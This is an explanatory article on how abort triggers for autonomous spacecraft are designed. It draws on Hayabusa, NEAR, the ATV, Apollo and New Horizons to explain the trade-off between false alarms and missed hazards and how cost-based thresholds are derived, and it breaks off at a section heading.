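# Setting abort triggers in autonomous spacecraft: false alarms against missed hazards

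## What an abort trigger does and how it can be wrong

An abort trigger is the onboard rule that ends a spacecraft's descent, flyby manoeuvre or landing when the data suggest danger. On 20 November 2005, the trigger fired on Hayabusa, a Japanese probe sent to bring back a sample of the asteroid Itokawa, during its final fall from 17 metres. Japan's space agency, JAXA, reported in *Hayabusa Landed on and Took Off from Itokawa successfully* (2005) that the obstacle sensors had detected "some kind of catch-light". The probe's tilt was outside the limits for a safe climb, so it kept falling and came to rest on the asteroid.

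To abort is to end a planned operation early and move to a safer state. The trigger is the combination of sensors, software and a rule that determines when an abort is needed. Such rules are unusually hard to get right in asteroid sampling, because the spacecraft has to touch the surface to succeed and a bad contact can wreck it. Hayabusa reached the asteroid Itokawa in September 2005 and tried twice to collect a sample that November. Its successor, Hayabusa2, touched down on the asteroid Ryugu on 22 February and 11 July 2019, according to *Hayabusa2*, an account by Yasuda, Matsushima and Kamiya, engineers at the spacecraft's manufacturer, NEC. NASA's OSIRIS-REx, whose team called an abort a "wave-off", sampled the asteroid Bennu in October 2020 using a hazard map, which is stored on board and marks where engineers judge contact with the surface too dangerous.

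### Why the decision belongs on board

No one on Earth could have made the decision on 20 November. A signal took around 17 minutes to reach Hayabusa, according to the news report *Prospects For Hayabusa Returning Asteroid Sample To Earth In Question* (2005), so a controller's instant reply to a warning would have arrived 34 minutes after the warning left the probe. Kawaguchi, Uesugi and Fujiwara (2006), in *Hayabusa*, give about forty minutes for the round trip. Both figures are longer than the fall itself, which took about 30 minutes. By JAXA's reconstruction, the free fall began at 5:40 a.m. Japanese time and the probe first touched the ground at around 6:10.

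The same calculation works for any slow descent. *Motion Planning of Intelligent Explorer for Asteroid Exploration Mission* (Kubota, Hashimoto and Kawaguchi, 2008) gives a planned speed of 10 centimetres per second for the descent from 500 metres. At that speed, a craft drops a little over 200 metres in 34 minutes, so if it sends a warning from below that height, the reply arrives after contact.

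Controllers also had little data during the landing. At 17 metres the probe turned to match the slope of the ground and, as planned, stopped sending telemetry. It sent only a carrier signal, from which controllers could work out little more than the craft's speed along the line of sight. They lost even that signal for a while, because the landing happened while tracking was passing from NASA's antennas to Japan's station at Usuda. JAXA did not learn that the trigger had fired until it had spent two days retrieving and analysing the recorded data.

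Higher up, people still have time to take part in the decision to abort. During a rehearsal on 4 November, Hayabusa's navigation computer found data that did not meet its requirements at about 700 metres, and the abort command came from Earth, as SpaceDaily reported. From about 500 metres down, for the last hour of flight, the spacecraft guided itself, according to Kawaguchi, Uo and Hashimoto (2006), in *Hayabusa*. Yasuda and colleagues put the handover much higher for Hayabusa2, at 5 kilometres, because below that the communication delay and errors in the estimate of Ryugu's gravity together made control from Earth too inaccurate.

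The first Hayabusa had one more human check during its descent. Kubota and colleagues write that at 100 metres the software looked for a "continue" command from the ground, and without one it would break off the descent and return to its home position. This was a go/no-go point, a planned moment at which people or software must approve the next step. A lost command would cause an abort, which is the cautious default.

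A craft's fallback is the state it goes to after an abort, together with the manoeuvre that takes it there. Hayabusa's fallback was the home position. A fallback is available only until the point of no return, after which no abort can reach it safely. The decision window is the interval before that point in which a go or an abort can still take effect. For a controller on Earth, the window closes 34 minutes early, because the evidence takes 17 minutes to reach Earth and the command takes another 17 to reach the craft.

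### Condition, trigger, response

Engineers design and test the parts of an abort separately. *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology* (Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes these parts for NASA's Space Launch System, a rocket built to carry astronauts. The abort condition is a vehicle state or behaviour that threatens the crew and calls for an abort. The trigger is the mechanism that detects this condition. The response is the action that follows, which on a rocket means pulling the crew clear and on an asteroid probe usually means firing thrusters to climb away.

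An abort trigger uses several sensors that measure the same quantity. Software first rejects suspect measurements, a step known as sensor data qualification. The flight computer then combines the remaining readings into one value and compares it with the threshold, the value beyond which the trigger fires. Usually the combined value has to stay beyond the threshold for a set time or number of samples, called the persistence, so that a single spike does not end the flight. On the rocket in Melcher and colleagues' example, the crew then receives a recommendation, but a probe has no crew, so its software has to act on the result.

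Any of these parts can fail while the others work. The condition can fail because people write the list of dangers in advance and may leave one out. Kubota and colleagues name five events that would make Hayabusa stop and return: loss of data from the laser altimeter, from the short-range laser finder or from the camera, an obstacle under the solar panels, and a large error in the craft's orientation or rate of turn. None of the five covers a probe that has accidentally settled on the ground. Hayabusa did this and stayed there until controllers ordered it off, even though its thrusters were able to lift it.

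The clearest case of a faulty trigger comes from another asteroid mission, NASA's NEAR probe. On 20 December 1998 NEAR lit its main engine to match speed with the asteroid Eros, and the burn stopped within a fraction of a second. The accelerometers had registered the engine's normal start-up jolt, which exceeded a safety limit on sideways acceleration. The review board concluded that the limit was too low (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999, *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998*). It was sensible to guard against uncontrolled sideways thrust, but none occurred that day. Data from the engine's only earlier firing, in July 1997, showed a similar jolt, but nobody had appreciated its significance.

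NEAR's response then also failed, because the script for an aborted burn lacked the commands to hand control of the craft's orientation back from the thrusters to the reaction wheels, flywheels that turn a spacecraft without using fuel. NEAR swung past the Sun-facing position it was meant to hold and was out of contact for 27 hours. The team had loaded a back-up burn for the following day, so the false alarm might have done little harm if the response had worked. Instead, NEAR used 29 kilograms of fuel and its arrival at Eros was delayed by 13 months. It is still unclear how much of this was due to the missing commands, because the board ran 128 simulations and never reproduced the whole episode.

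In Hayabusa's simpler case, the trigger fired, but a second safety rule, the limit on tilt for a powered climb, blocked the response. A correct response can also be too slow. Lo, Johnson and Breckenridge, in *Application of Fault Management Theory to the Quantitative Selection*, rate a rocket's abort system on how correctly it estimates the state of the vehicle and how fast it responds to the failure.

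### The four outcomes

Leave the response aside and judge only the trigger. It either fires or does not, and continuing is either dangerous or safe.

| | Continuing is dangerous | Continuing is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires** | Correct abort: costs propellant, calendar time and one of few attempts, and saves the craft | False alarm: costs the same propellant, time and attempt, and saves nothing |
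| **Trigger does not fire** | Missed hazard: can cost the craft, with any sample aboard | Correct continuation: no abort cost, and the attempt goes ahead |

A false alarm is also called a false positive, and a missed hazard a false negative. Lo and colleagues ask for low rates of both.

An aborted descent uses fuel and time, and Hayabusa had little of either to spare at the asteroid Itokawa. By October 2005 two of the probe's three reaction wheels had failed, and it was using its chemical thrusters to hold its orientation. It had to cut that fuel use to get home, according to JAXA's *Current Status of Hayabusa and Events Scheduled in November* (2005), and an aborted descent drew on the same fuel. After the rehearsal of 4 November failed, JAXA moved it to the 12th and scheduled the two sampling attempts for the 19th and the 25th, as it announced in *Hayabusa approached within 70 meters of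 Itokawa* (2005). The probe had to leave for Earth by early December, so one abort used up about a week of a month that had room for two sampling attempts.

The probe itself was also at risk. Its obstacle sensors scanned the ground under two solar panels, each about 4.2 by 1.4 metres, because the panels powered the ion engine that was to bring the craft home, according to Lakdawalla (2005) in *Getting ready for Hayabusa's touchdown*. A rock that broke a panel could have stranded the probe at Itokawa with its sample on board.

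Actual events are hard to place in the table, because calling an alarm false is a claim about what would have happened if the craft had continued. Normally the craft climbs away and nobody finds out. Hayabusa is a rare exception because it kept descending after the alarm. It bounced twice and settled, JAXA found no serious damage in the first days, and Kubota and colleagues later judged the sensor signal too sensitive, all of which suggests a false alarm. But JAXA also thought the tip of a solar panel may have been resting on the ground, and the sensors were there to prevent that kind of contact.

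### One threshold, two errors

Suppose a sensor measures only the strength of the light reflected from the ground below. Rocks reflect more light than open ground on average, but some harmless patches look brighter than some rocks. Wherever engineers set the abort threshold, a few safe readings will lie above it and a few dangerous ones below. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hazards, and engineers can't reduce one error without increasing the other unless they change the sensor.

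In an invented example, a sensor's readings over safe ground follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Its readings over a hazard follow a bell curve with the same spread, centred on 2. A better sensor separates the two curves more widely, with the hazard curve centred on 3.

| Threshold | False alarms, as a share of safe cases (either sensor) | Missed hazards, as a share of dangerous cases (first sensor) | Missed hazards, as a share of dangerous cases (better sensor) |
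|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% | 7% |
| 2.0 | 2% | 50% | 16% |

Raising the first sensor's threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 cuts false alarms by more than half but nearly doubles missed hazards. At 1.5, the better sensor has a false-alarm rate and a missed-hazard rate of 7 per cent each. Both are lower than the first sensor's rates at 1.0, and no threshold on the first sensor gets both that low.

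A receiver operating characteristic curve shows the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. For every possible threshold, it plots the share of dangerous cases that the trigger catches against the share of safe cases in which it fires anyway. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve. A better sensor has a different curve, closer to the corner where the trigger catches every hazard and raises no false alarms. A trigger that fired at random would give a straight diagonal. To choose a threshold, engineers also need to know how serious the consequences of each error are and how often the ground is dangerous.

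The curve runs from a trigger that always fires to one that never does. Engineers can reach the second end directly with an inhibit, a setting that stops a trigger or its response from acting. Hayabusa's software used inhibits to switch its abort functions on and off in different phases of the descent. For the second attempt, on 26 November, the team left the obstacle sensors running but stopped them from causing an abort. *The Longest Day of "HAYABUSA"* (Matogawa, 2005) recounts that the sensors signalled an obstacle again and the probe went on to touch down.

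The trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards can sometimes be improved without new hardware. NEAR's review board thought the software should have ignored the accelerometers during the brief start-up jolt, or at least filtered the readings more heavily or raised the limit for that moment. Ignoring them would have disabled the check for a fraction of a second but kept the limit tight for the rest of the 15-minute burn. A permanently higher limit would also have prevented the false alarm, but it would have weakened protection throughout the burn.

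Some hazards will be missed at any threshold because the sensors cannot detect them. Hayabusa's four pairs of obstacle sensors could detect objects larger than 10 centimetres, but they covered almost half of the area beneath the solar panels. A rock under the rest of that area would not have set them off at any threshold.

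## Find where an abort is possible and what it leads to

Detecting a hazard helps only if the craft still has time to get away and somewhere safe to go. Designing a trigger therefore starts with a timeline of the operation. For each phase, engineers mark the last moment a command from Earth can take effect, the last moment the onboard software can abort, and the fallback that an abort at that point leads to.

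An abort is possible only as long as this condition holds:

*detection time + decision time + manoeuvre time < time to harm*

Detection time runs from the start of the danger to when the trigger registers it, including any time the rule requires a reading to persist. Decision time covers the choice and, if people on Earth make it, the signal's round trip. Manoeuvre time ends when the craft is out of danger, which can be well after the engine lights. Time to harm runs from the start of the danger to the damage, if nobody intervenes. Nobody knows any of the four exactly, so a careful designer uses high estimates for the first three and a low one for time to harm.

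Over Hayabusa's last 200 metres, the signal delay was too long for controllers on Earth to decide whether to abort, but for most of that distance the onboard software had ample time. At 10 centimetres per second, the probe would descend one metre while the software waited ten seconds to check that a warning persisted. A lunar lander descending at 1.5 metres per second would drop 15 metres in those ten seconds, so it has much less time to gather evidence.

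NASA's Apollo planners also chose who would decide on an abort according to how much time was available. Hyle, Foggatt and Weber (1972) describe the arrangement for launch in *Apollo Experience Report*. If a failure could quickly destroy the rocket, an automatic system or the crew started the abort. If the guidance drifted slowly, controllers compared the flight with the plan and told the crew when to abort. Controllers also decided what to do when an upper-stage engine stopped too early, because they had better tracking than the crew.

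Some phases have no useful abort. When an Apollo crew fired the engine to leave lunar orbit for Earth, the rule was to finish the burn. According to Hyle and colleagues, the crew was to ignore engine and spacecraft faults until then and to steer by hand if the guidance failed. If the engine cut out, they were to restart it within about 30 seconds if possible. The ship had no backup engine for this burn, and stopping halfway could leave the crew in an orbit that needed another burn to escape. The timeline for such a phase has no last moment for an abort, and any trigger that could stop the engine needs an inhibit.

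The table compares four kinds of operation, each with one example mission. The Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV) was Europe's uncrewed supply ship for the International Space Station, and New Horizons is the NASA probe that flew past Pluto in 2015.

| Operation | Last useful command from the ground | Last onboard abort | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow descent to a small asteroid (Hayabusa) | 34 minutes before contact, at a height of about 200 metres | Shortly before contact, if the craft's tilt allows a climb | Climb back to the home position and try again |
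| Rendezvous with a station (ATV) | During the final approach, because the signal delay is short | During the final approach | Back away to a safe path and wait |
| Powered lunar descent (Apollo) | Advice only near the surface | About 40 metres up on the planned path if the descent engine fails; lower if it still works | Lunar orbit, then a meeting with the command ship |
| Planetary flyby (New Horizons) | 10 days before closest approach for a change of course | None in the encounter itself: the probe carries on after a fault | A safer path with poorer science, and no second attempt |

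The asteroid descent is the easiest of the four operations to abort. Itokawa's gravity is so weak that a probe descending at 10 centimetres per second can start backing away by changing its velocity by little more than that. OSIRIS-REx could retreat from Bennu just as easily. In each of the other three operations, a different limit constrains the abort.

### Rendezvous: backing away from a station

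A spacecraft approaching a space station is meant to make contact, and a failed approach can damage a station with people inside. The usual abort is to stop or retreat. Designers can also choose a passively safe drift, a path on which the spacecraft misses the station even if its engines never fire again.

The ATV had to approach at a preset speed and stay inside a funnel-shaped corridor that narrowed towards the station. Any abnormal behaviour would automatically start a Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre, according to ESA's *Final approach of ATV towards ISS* (2006). Controllers in Toulouse and the station's crew could also order it. The position limit tightens as the ship gets closer because a ship a few metres off course has plenty of time to correct the error when it is far out, but too little before contact when it is close.

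People's roles also changed with distance. ESA explained that the astronauts could follow the ship's data and order it away as soon as a radio link existed, at 40 to 50 kilometres. They worked from a small set of measurements, mainly the ship's position relative to the station, and so provided a check independent of the controllers. Beyond 20 metres, though, their main job after a failure was to report it to the ground, according to ESA's account in The Register (2008). The ship covered about the last 250 metres in half an hour, an average of 14 centimetres per second. At that speed the final 20 metres would take a little over two minutes, which leaves little time for a discussion with Toulouse.

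The crew could command HOLD, RETREAT, ESCAPE or ABORT, depending on the problem. Milder responses let a crew with a weak suspicion stop the ship and check without giving up the day's attempt.

ESA put the ATV's strongest response under the control of a separate computer, the Monitoring and Safing Unit. When this unit detects a critical failure, it cuts off the ship's normal control system and commands the escape manoeuvre itself (ESA, *A Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre is initiated and the ATV backs away*, 2006). A fault in the normal control system therefore can't also disable the escape. Once the ship has backed away, the unit turns it towards the Sun so that the solar panels keep it powered, a step that NEAR's aborted burn showed to be necessary.

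The first ATV, Jules Verne, tested the whole response on 14 March 2008. The test began at 08:57 Central European Time, and controllers confirmed its success shortly after 10:45, according to *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Maneuver* (2008). Because ESA had planned the test, it showed that the ship could back away and survive, but not how reliably the safety unit would recognise a real failure or how often it would react to a harmless one. ESA's pre-flight plan, *Jules Verne*, allowed for two deliberate retreats and scheduled docking for the third attempt, on the third day, so an abort at a station can delay docking by as little as a day.

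### Lunar descent: when the ascent engine is too late

The Apollo lunar module had two stages. The lower stage carried the descent engine, which slowed it for landing. The upper stage carried the crew and its own ascent engine, so it could separate and return to orbit. If the descent engine failed on the way down, the crew had to drop the lower stage, light the ascent engine and stop falling before they hit the ground.

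Close to the surface, they would run out of height. Engineers called the limit the abort boundary, or "dead-man curve". Ennis (1972), in *APS Abort Boundary in LM Descent in Apollo Lunar Landing Missions*, gives a rule of thumb for it:

*boundary height in feet = 80 + 10 × descent rate in feet per second*

In metric units, this is 24 metres plus ten times the descent rate in metres per second. Ennis's calculation assumes that the descent engine's thrust drops to zero and that four seconds then pass while the crew reacts, the stages separate and the ascent engine starts. It also assumes that the module is upright, that the ascent engine gives full thrust as soon as it starts, and that the module just clears the ground.

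Suppose the module is sinking at 1.5 metres per second when its engine fails. Lunar gravity increases that speed by about 1.6 metres per second each second, so after four seconds the module has fallen 19 metres and is sinking at 8 metres per second. If the ascent engine can then slow it at about the same rate, the module needs another 20 metres to stop. The total is 39 metres, almost exactly what the rule gives.

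By the same arithmetic, with a delay of two seconds instead of four, the module would need only about 13 metres. According to Ennis, mission planners and crews considered the four-second allowance very conservative. A quick crew might therefore have survived an engine failure some way below the official boundary.

On Apollo 15's planned path, the lunar module crossed the boundary at 132 feet (40 metres), 25 seconds before touchdown. Most of the real flights spent longer below it than planned.

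| Mission | Planned time below the boundary | Actual time below the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11 | 55 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Apollo 12 | 39 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Apollo 14 | 32 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Apollo 15 | 25 seconds | 70 seconds |

Apollo 15's commander, David Scott, deliberately descended fast and then hovered while he looked for a good spot. It is not clear that his method added any risk compared with another landing that included a search, which is the fair comparison. If an engine is equally likely to fail in any second, 70 seconds of exposure carries almost three times the risk of 25. But Ennis points out that the planned path was an artificial baseline, because it allowed no time for choosing a place to land. A crew that has to hover and search will be exposed for a while in any case, and it can finish the search sooner by starting it early.

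The boundary applied only when the descent engine had failed. If the engine still worked, the crew could abort from lower down by opening the throttle. That option ended at the "BINGO" call, when the remaining propellant was just enough for the five seconds of full thrust needed to start an abort. The same propellant would last for 20 seconds of hovering, so a crew that was below the boundary and didn't abort at the call had to land within 20 seconds. The point of no return depends on what has gone wrong, so a timeline needs a separate entry for each failure it covers.

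Aborting above the boundary was still hazardous, because the abandoned lower stage would fall to the Moon with its unused propellant aboard. In *Hazards Associated with a LEM Abort Near the Lunar Surface*, Teixeira studied the danger to the climbing crew from the pressure and fragments when it hit. *What If an Apollo Lunar Module Ran Low on Fuel* (2015) reports that his study covered the period from 65 to 20 seconds before touchdown, when he assumed the module would be between 338 and 100 feet up. An engineer who checks only whether the engine can stop the fall would miss this hazard.

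NASA also set rules for higher altitudes, to keep the module from reaching the boundary in a bad state. The most important rule was needed because the guidance system's own estimate of height wasn't accurate enough for a safe landing. The landing radar measured the true height, and if it had not corrected the estimate by an estimated height of 10,000 feet (about 3 kilometres), the crew had to abort.

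Even a good radar reading could put the module in danger. Hyle and colleagues explain that if the module was much higher than its computer had estimated, the computer would steer down steeply to get back to its targets. The module could then be sinking too fast for the ascent engine to stop it in time. So NASA required a check on the size of the correction before the computer used it, and an abort if the correction was too large. The crew had the final say on height and speed near the surface because a signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to Earth and back, which would have used up most of the four-second allowance.

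After an abort, the crew still had to rendezvous with the command ship. Early plans used different rendezvous techniques for aborts at different times, which made the procedures hard to learn and fly. From 1969, the software chose an orbit to suit the time of the abort, so the crew could approach the command ship in the same way after any abort in the first ten minutes of the powered descent. After a later abort, the same approach took one more orbit of the Moon. If the lunar module could no longer manoeuvre, the command ship could come down to fetch it, as long as the module was at least 30,000 feet up.

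### Flyby: New Horizons at Pluto

The New Horizons spacecraft passed Pluto on 14 July 2015 at about 14 kilometres per second and could neither stop nor turn back. To protect itself from a hazard near Pluto, it had to change course well before it arrived or shield itself as it went by. *Encounter Design, Planning, and Navigation* (Holdridge, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives a round-trip signal time of about nine hours, while the main events of the flyby took only three.

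Astronomers found two more moons of Pluto in 2011 and 2012, and dust from small moons might lie in the probe's path. At the probe's speed, a particle the size of a grain of rice could be lethal, according to NASA. *New Horizons Ring Collision Hazard* (2017) reports that the mission's limit was an average of fewer than 0.1 impacts by particles of a ten-thousandth of a gram or more, with a goal of fewer than 0.01. If impacts are random, those averages mean a chance of about 10 per cent and 1 per cent, respectively, of at least one such hit. The limit was somewhat cautious, because engineers had designed the shield to stop particles three times as heavy.

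By 2013, the New Horizons team and an independent review board had put the chance of losing the mission to dust on the planned path at 0.3 per cent, according to Universe Today's *New Horizons Spacecraft Stays the Course for Pluto System Encounter*. The team still prepared three other trajectories in case the probe's camera found a hazard on approach. These "safe havens", as the team called them, passed through regions where its models predicted very little dust. All three kept the planned arrival time, which saved fuel. But on any of them the probe would have lost some observations and made others under worse conditions, so switching because of a false alarm would have permanently reduced the mission's scientific results.

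The options ran out one by one:

| Time before closest approach | What the team could still do |
|---|---|
| 22 days and 16 days | Use the latest images to decide whether to switch to another trajectory |
| 20, 14 and 10 days | Fire the engine to correct or change the course |
| Less than 10 days | No change of course; load the normal command sequence or a protective one |
| 7 days | Start the nine-day encounter sequence |
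| Final week | Correct the timing of the sequence and the stored positions of Pluto and its moons |

In the protective sequence, the probe would fly with its dish antenna facing forward as a shield during the most dangerous hours. According to The Planetary Society's *New Horizons* (2013), this would give about three times the protection but leave the cameras less free to point at their targets. The Planetary Society's *New Horizons* (2014) explains that the probe could still change trajectory in response to images taken 18 days out, but after a search at 12 days, using the antenna as a shield would be the only option left.

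Waiting also meant that a course change needed a larger burn. To move the probe's path sideways by 10,000 kilometres, the engine has to change its speed by about 6 metres per second if 20 days remain, and by about 12 if 10 days remain. But the camera sees faint objects better from closer in, so an early decision had to rely on worse images. The team eased this conflict by shortening the work between the decision and the burn. For example, navigators calculated the probe's orbit while scientists were still searching the images. The hours saved on decision and manoeuvre left more time for detection.

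The search found no hazards, and NASA kept the probe on its planned path. Within five days of closest approach, the probe's dust counter recorded one possible impact. *The New Horizons and Hubble Space Telescope Search For Rings* (2017) attributes it to ordinary dust from the outer solar system, because it happened millions of kilometres from Pluto. That supports the decision to continue, although one safe passage would have been likely even if the true risk had been ten times the estimate.

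### Keyholes and the decision window

A keyhole is a small region or short interval that a trajectory has to pass through. At Pluto, it was what Holdridge and colleagues call the "delivery box", which measured 100 by 150 kilometres. Outside this box, the probe would have missed some of its scientific goals. The probe also needed estimates of its position inside the box to within 33 by 66 kilometres and of its arrival time to within 100 seconds, because it pointed its cameras by calculation and couldn't track Pluto on its own.

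The decision window for a keyhole opens when measurements are good enough to show whether the craft will miss it, and closes at the last manoeuvre that could still correct the path. For the position, the window was narrow but usable. Only the final rounds of images and burns were accurate enough to hit the box, and the last possible burn was ten days before the encounter. The team made its last correction 14 days before, on 30 June.

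The team had no window for correcting the arrival time with a burn, because the camera couldn't measure it precisely enough until three or four days before closest approach, about a week after the last opportunity for one. So they left the arrival time alone and prepared to shift the probe's whole command sequence by the right number of seconds if Pluto turned out to be early or late. They never needed to, because New Horizons passed 45 kilometres from its aim point and 88 seconds early, narrowly within the 100-second limit.

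The team used the same approach for its next target, Arrokoth, a small body that the probe passed in January 2019. There too, the team could choose an alternate trajectory as late as ten days before the encounter, according to *The New Horizons Kuiper Belt Extended Mission* (2018).

### When the fallback would cost the mission

On 4 July 2015, ten days before the flyby, the probe went into safe mode, its usual fallback after a fault. According to Bowman (2023) in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, the main computer was compressing old data when the commands for the encounter arrived, and it couldn't compress the data and store the commands at the same time. When the onboard fault software stopped receiving the computer's regular "heartbeat" signal, it switched to the backup computer. The probe dropped its current commands and began to spin slowly.

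Controllers lost contact at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:11 p.m. NASA later found a timing flaw in the commands but no fault in the hardware or software. The main computer had stopped responding, so the alarm was not plainly false.

The team had allowed time for a recovery. It estimated that recovering from a fault it had never seen before would take about four days, and most of the essential observations started three days before closest approach, so it scheduled the encounter sequence to start seven days before. The probe was ready for the sequence about 44 hours after the loss of contact, and the sequence started on time on 7 July. The probe missed 30 non-essential observations because of the recovery, less than 1 per cent of the science planned for 4 to 16 July, according to Vatican Observatory.

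The same 44 hours would have been disastrous if they had begun on 13 July, because the probe would have been spinning with no active commands as it passed Pluto. For the nine days of the encounter, the team therefore used a different fault response, which Rogers and Flanigan call the "Encounter State" in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution*. On the cruise to Pluto, a serious fault made the software suspend the command sequence and enter safe mode. In the Encounter State, the software would still detect the fault and act on it, for instance by changing computers, but it would continue the sequence and save as many observations as it could. Both computers held a copy of the sequence in permanent memory, so either could resume it after a reset.

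This response puts the probe at some extra risk to protect the science. The team accepted that risk because safe mode would certainly lose unrepeatable observations, while the probe could carry on through many faults. But the team still needed the probe to survive, because sending all its data home would take more than a year.

The team rehearsed the busiest 22 hours of the sequence in flight in 2012 and most of the nine days in 2013. Neither rehearsal could show how the probe would cope with every serious fault. The probe did not enter safe mode again between 4 July and the flyby, so the encounter did not test this either. As further protection against a loss, the team planned each essential observation more than once, at different times or with different instruments. The probe also sent home a sample of the best data from each instrument on 12 and 13 July, before the most dangerous part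 of the flight.

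## Put a cost on each error and derive the threshold

For the nine days around Pluto, the New Horizons team accepted a little more danger to the probe rather than lose observations for certain. Every abort threshold involves a comparison of that kind, and engineers can write it as a formula with four quantities:

- *p*: the probability that continuing destroys the craft, given what the sensors have shown so far
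- *L*: the loss if that happens
- *C*: the cost of an abort in propellant, time and lost opportunity
- *a*: the probability that the abort itself destroys the craft

If the craft continues, the expected loss is *pL*. If it aborts, it pays *C* for certain and risks *L* with probability *a*, which comes to *C + aL*. Aborting is cheaper when *pL* is greater than *C + aL*. Dividing by *L* gives the rule:

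*abort when p > a + C/L*

Suppose that losing the craft is 50 times as bad as an abort, and that one abort in 200 destroys the craft. An abort is then justified only if it lowers the risk of loss by more than 1/50, or 2 percentage points. Because the abort itself carries a 0.5 per cent risk, the threshold is 2.5 per cent. At a risk of 2 per cent the craft should continue, even though an abort would be four times safer, because aborting would lower the risk by only 1.5 percentage points.

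NASA's Space Launch System has both kinds of abort cost. A false alarm loses the mission (*C*) and, as Lo and colleagues point out, adds a small chance of losing the crew (*a*), because the escape rocket may not fire or the parachutes may not open even when the launcher is working perfectly.

### What the rule assumes

The rule applies to a single decision that cannot wait. If the spacecraft has time, it can take another reading before deciding, which can be better than aborting or continuing immediately.

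The formula also assumes that continuing ends in complete success or complete loss. In practice, a spacecraft can touch down unharmed and still collect nothing. That possibility makes continuing less attractive, so the threshold should be lower than the formula gives.

Using expected losses means treating a 1 per cent chance of losing the craft as equivalent to a certain loss of a hundredth of its value. An agency that has only one craft and will not get another may reasonably consider the 1 per cent chance worse.

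Finally, the formula includes the cost of the abort even when the abort destroys the craft. If *L* already includes the cost of the failed mission, the formula counts that cost twice, and the exact threshold is *a + (1 − a)C/L*. The difference is negligible when *a* is small.

*Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) assigns separate costs to losing the vehicle and failing the mission. In its example of a drone inspecting power lines, each cost is 2,000 units. A crash incurs both costs and an abort only the second, so *C/L* is one half. For a single decision, the drone should therefore turn back only if the probability of a crash is above 50 per cent, even if the flight home is perfectly safe. The threshold is this high because the example values the inspection as much as the drone.

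In their full model, the drone chooses again every minute and can fail on its way home. They prove the form of the best policy for the simplest version, where healthy and defective drones each have a constant failure rate. Early in the flight, the drone should abort once the probability of a defect passes a threshold. Close to the end, it should never abort. In between, there can be a period when it should carry on even with a confirmed defect, because *p − a*, the danger that an abort removes, is too small. A damaged drone may be about as likely to fail on the way home as in the few minutes left of the job, so turning back would give up the inspection and barely reduce the risk of losing the drone.

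The value of *a* can also depend on whether the alarm is true, because escaping from an exploding rocket is more dangerous than escaping from a healthy one, which is fairly safe. Let *h* be the probability that an abort fails when the danger is real, and suppose an abort after a false alarm is safe. The threshold then becomes *(C/L) / (1 − h)*.

Lo and colleagues give an invented example in which the crew escapes 90 per cent of the time with the earliest warning, 40 per cent with half a second less warning, and 10 per cent with 0.8 seconds less. If *C/L* is 1 per cent, the thresholds are 1.1, 2.5 and 10 per cent, so a late abort needs much stronger evidence because it seldom works.

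### From a probability to a sensor reading

A flight computer compares a reading with a limit, so engineers have to convert the threshold on *p* into a threshold on the reading. The conversion is simplest if a hazard always destroys the craft and safe ground never does, because *p* is then the probability that a hazard is present.

Let *π* be the prior probability of a hazard, meaning the share of descents that meet one, before the sensor adds anything. The likelihood ratio of a reading is how many times more likely that reading is over a hazard than over safe ground. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a hazard after the reading are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With *t* standing for *a + C/L*, the abort rule becomes:

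*abort when likelihood ratio > [t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − π) / π]*

The first bracket contains the costs, and the second accounts for how rare hazards are. In the drone example, the warning light is red in 90 per cent of readings when the drone is defective and in 26 per cent when it is healthy, so a red light multiplies the odds of a defect by about 3.4. If the probability of a defect was 1 per cent beforehand, one red light raises it to just over 3 per cent.

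The first invented sensor gives a continuous reading, with curves centred on 0 for safe ground and 2 for a hazard. The likelihood ratio at a reading *x* is *e^(2x − 2)*, which equals 1 at *x* = 1, where the two curves cross. The table shows the best threshold in three situations, with *a* set to zero.

| Share of descents with a hazard | Loss of the craft, in aborts | Best threshold on the reading | False alarms, as a share of safe cases | Missed hazards, as a share of dangerous cases |
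|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1% | 20 | 1.8 | 3% | 43% |
| 10% | 100 | −0.2 | 58% | 1% |

The sensor is the same in every row. In the second row, the craft is cheap enough and hazards are rare enough that the best trigger misses more than two hazards in five. In the third, the best trigger aborts more than half of the safe descents. A high rate of missed hazards or false alarms would not by itself show that the engineers had set the threshold badly.

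### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson took a different approach. The designer sets the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and then detects as many hazards as possible within it, without assigning a cost to each error. Their lemma shows that no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more hazards than a likelihood-ratio test. Both approaches therefore compare the likelihood ratio with a threshold, but they choose that threshold differently.

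If false alarms on the invented sensor are limited to 7 per cent, the threshold is 1.5 and the trigger catches 69 per cent of hazards. This method requires neither *π* nor *L*, so it is useful when nobody knows how often hazards occur, as on a first visit to an asteroid, or when a programme gives each subsystem its own allowance of false alarms. Some requirements limit both errors. Lo and colleagues report that engineers set the Space Launch System's loss-of-control thresholds from assumed limits on false alarms and on missed failures. Such a pair of limits may be impossible to meet. No threshold on the invented sensor gets both rates below 15 per cent, so engineers required to do so would need a better sensor or a second quantity to measure.

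A designer who fixes the false-alarm rate is still implicitly choosing how bad a loss is relative to an abort. If hazards occur in 1 per cent of descents, a limit of 1.5 is the best choice only when losing the craft is about 37 times as bad as an abort. If they occur in 0.1 per cent, the ratio must be about 370. A designer who has a usable estimate of the hazard rate and can even roughly compare the two losses does better to set the limit from them. OSIRIS-REx's limit of 0.5 per cent on the chance of damage is this kind of limit. If the abort itself is safe, it fits a loss 200 times as bad as a wave-off.

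Both approaches apply to a fixed set of readings. Sequential tests, in which the evidence also determines when to stop taking readings, need their own limits.

### When most aborts are false

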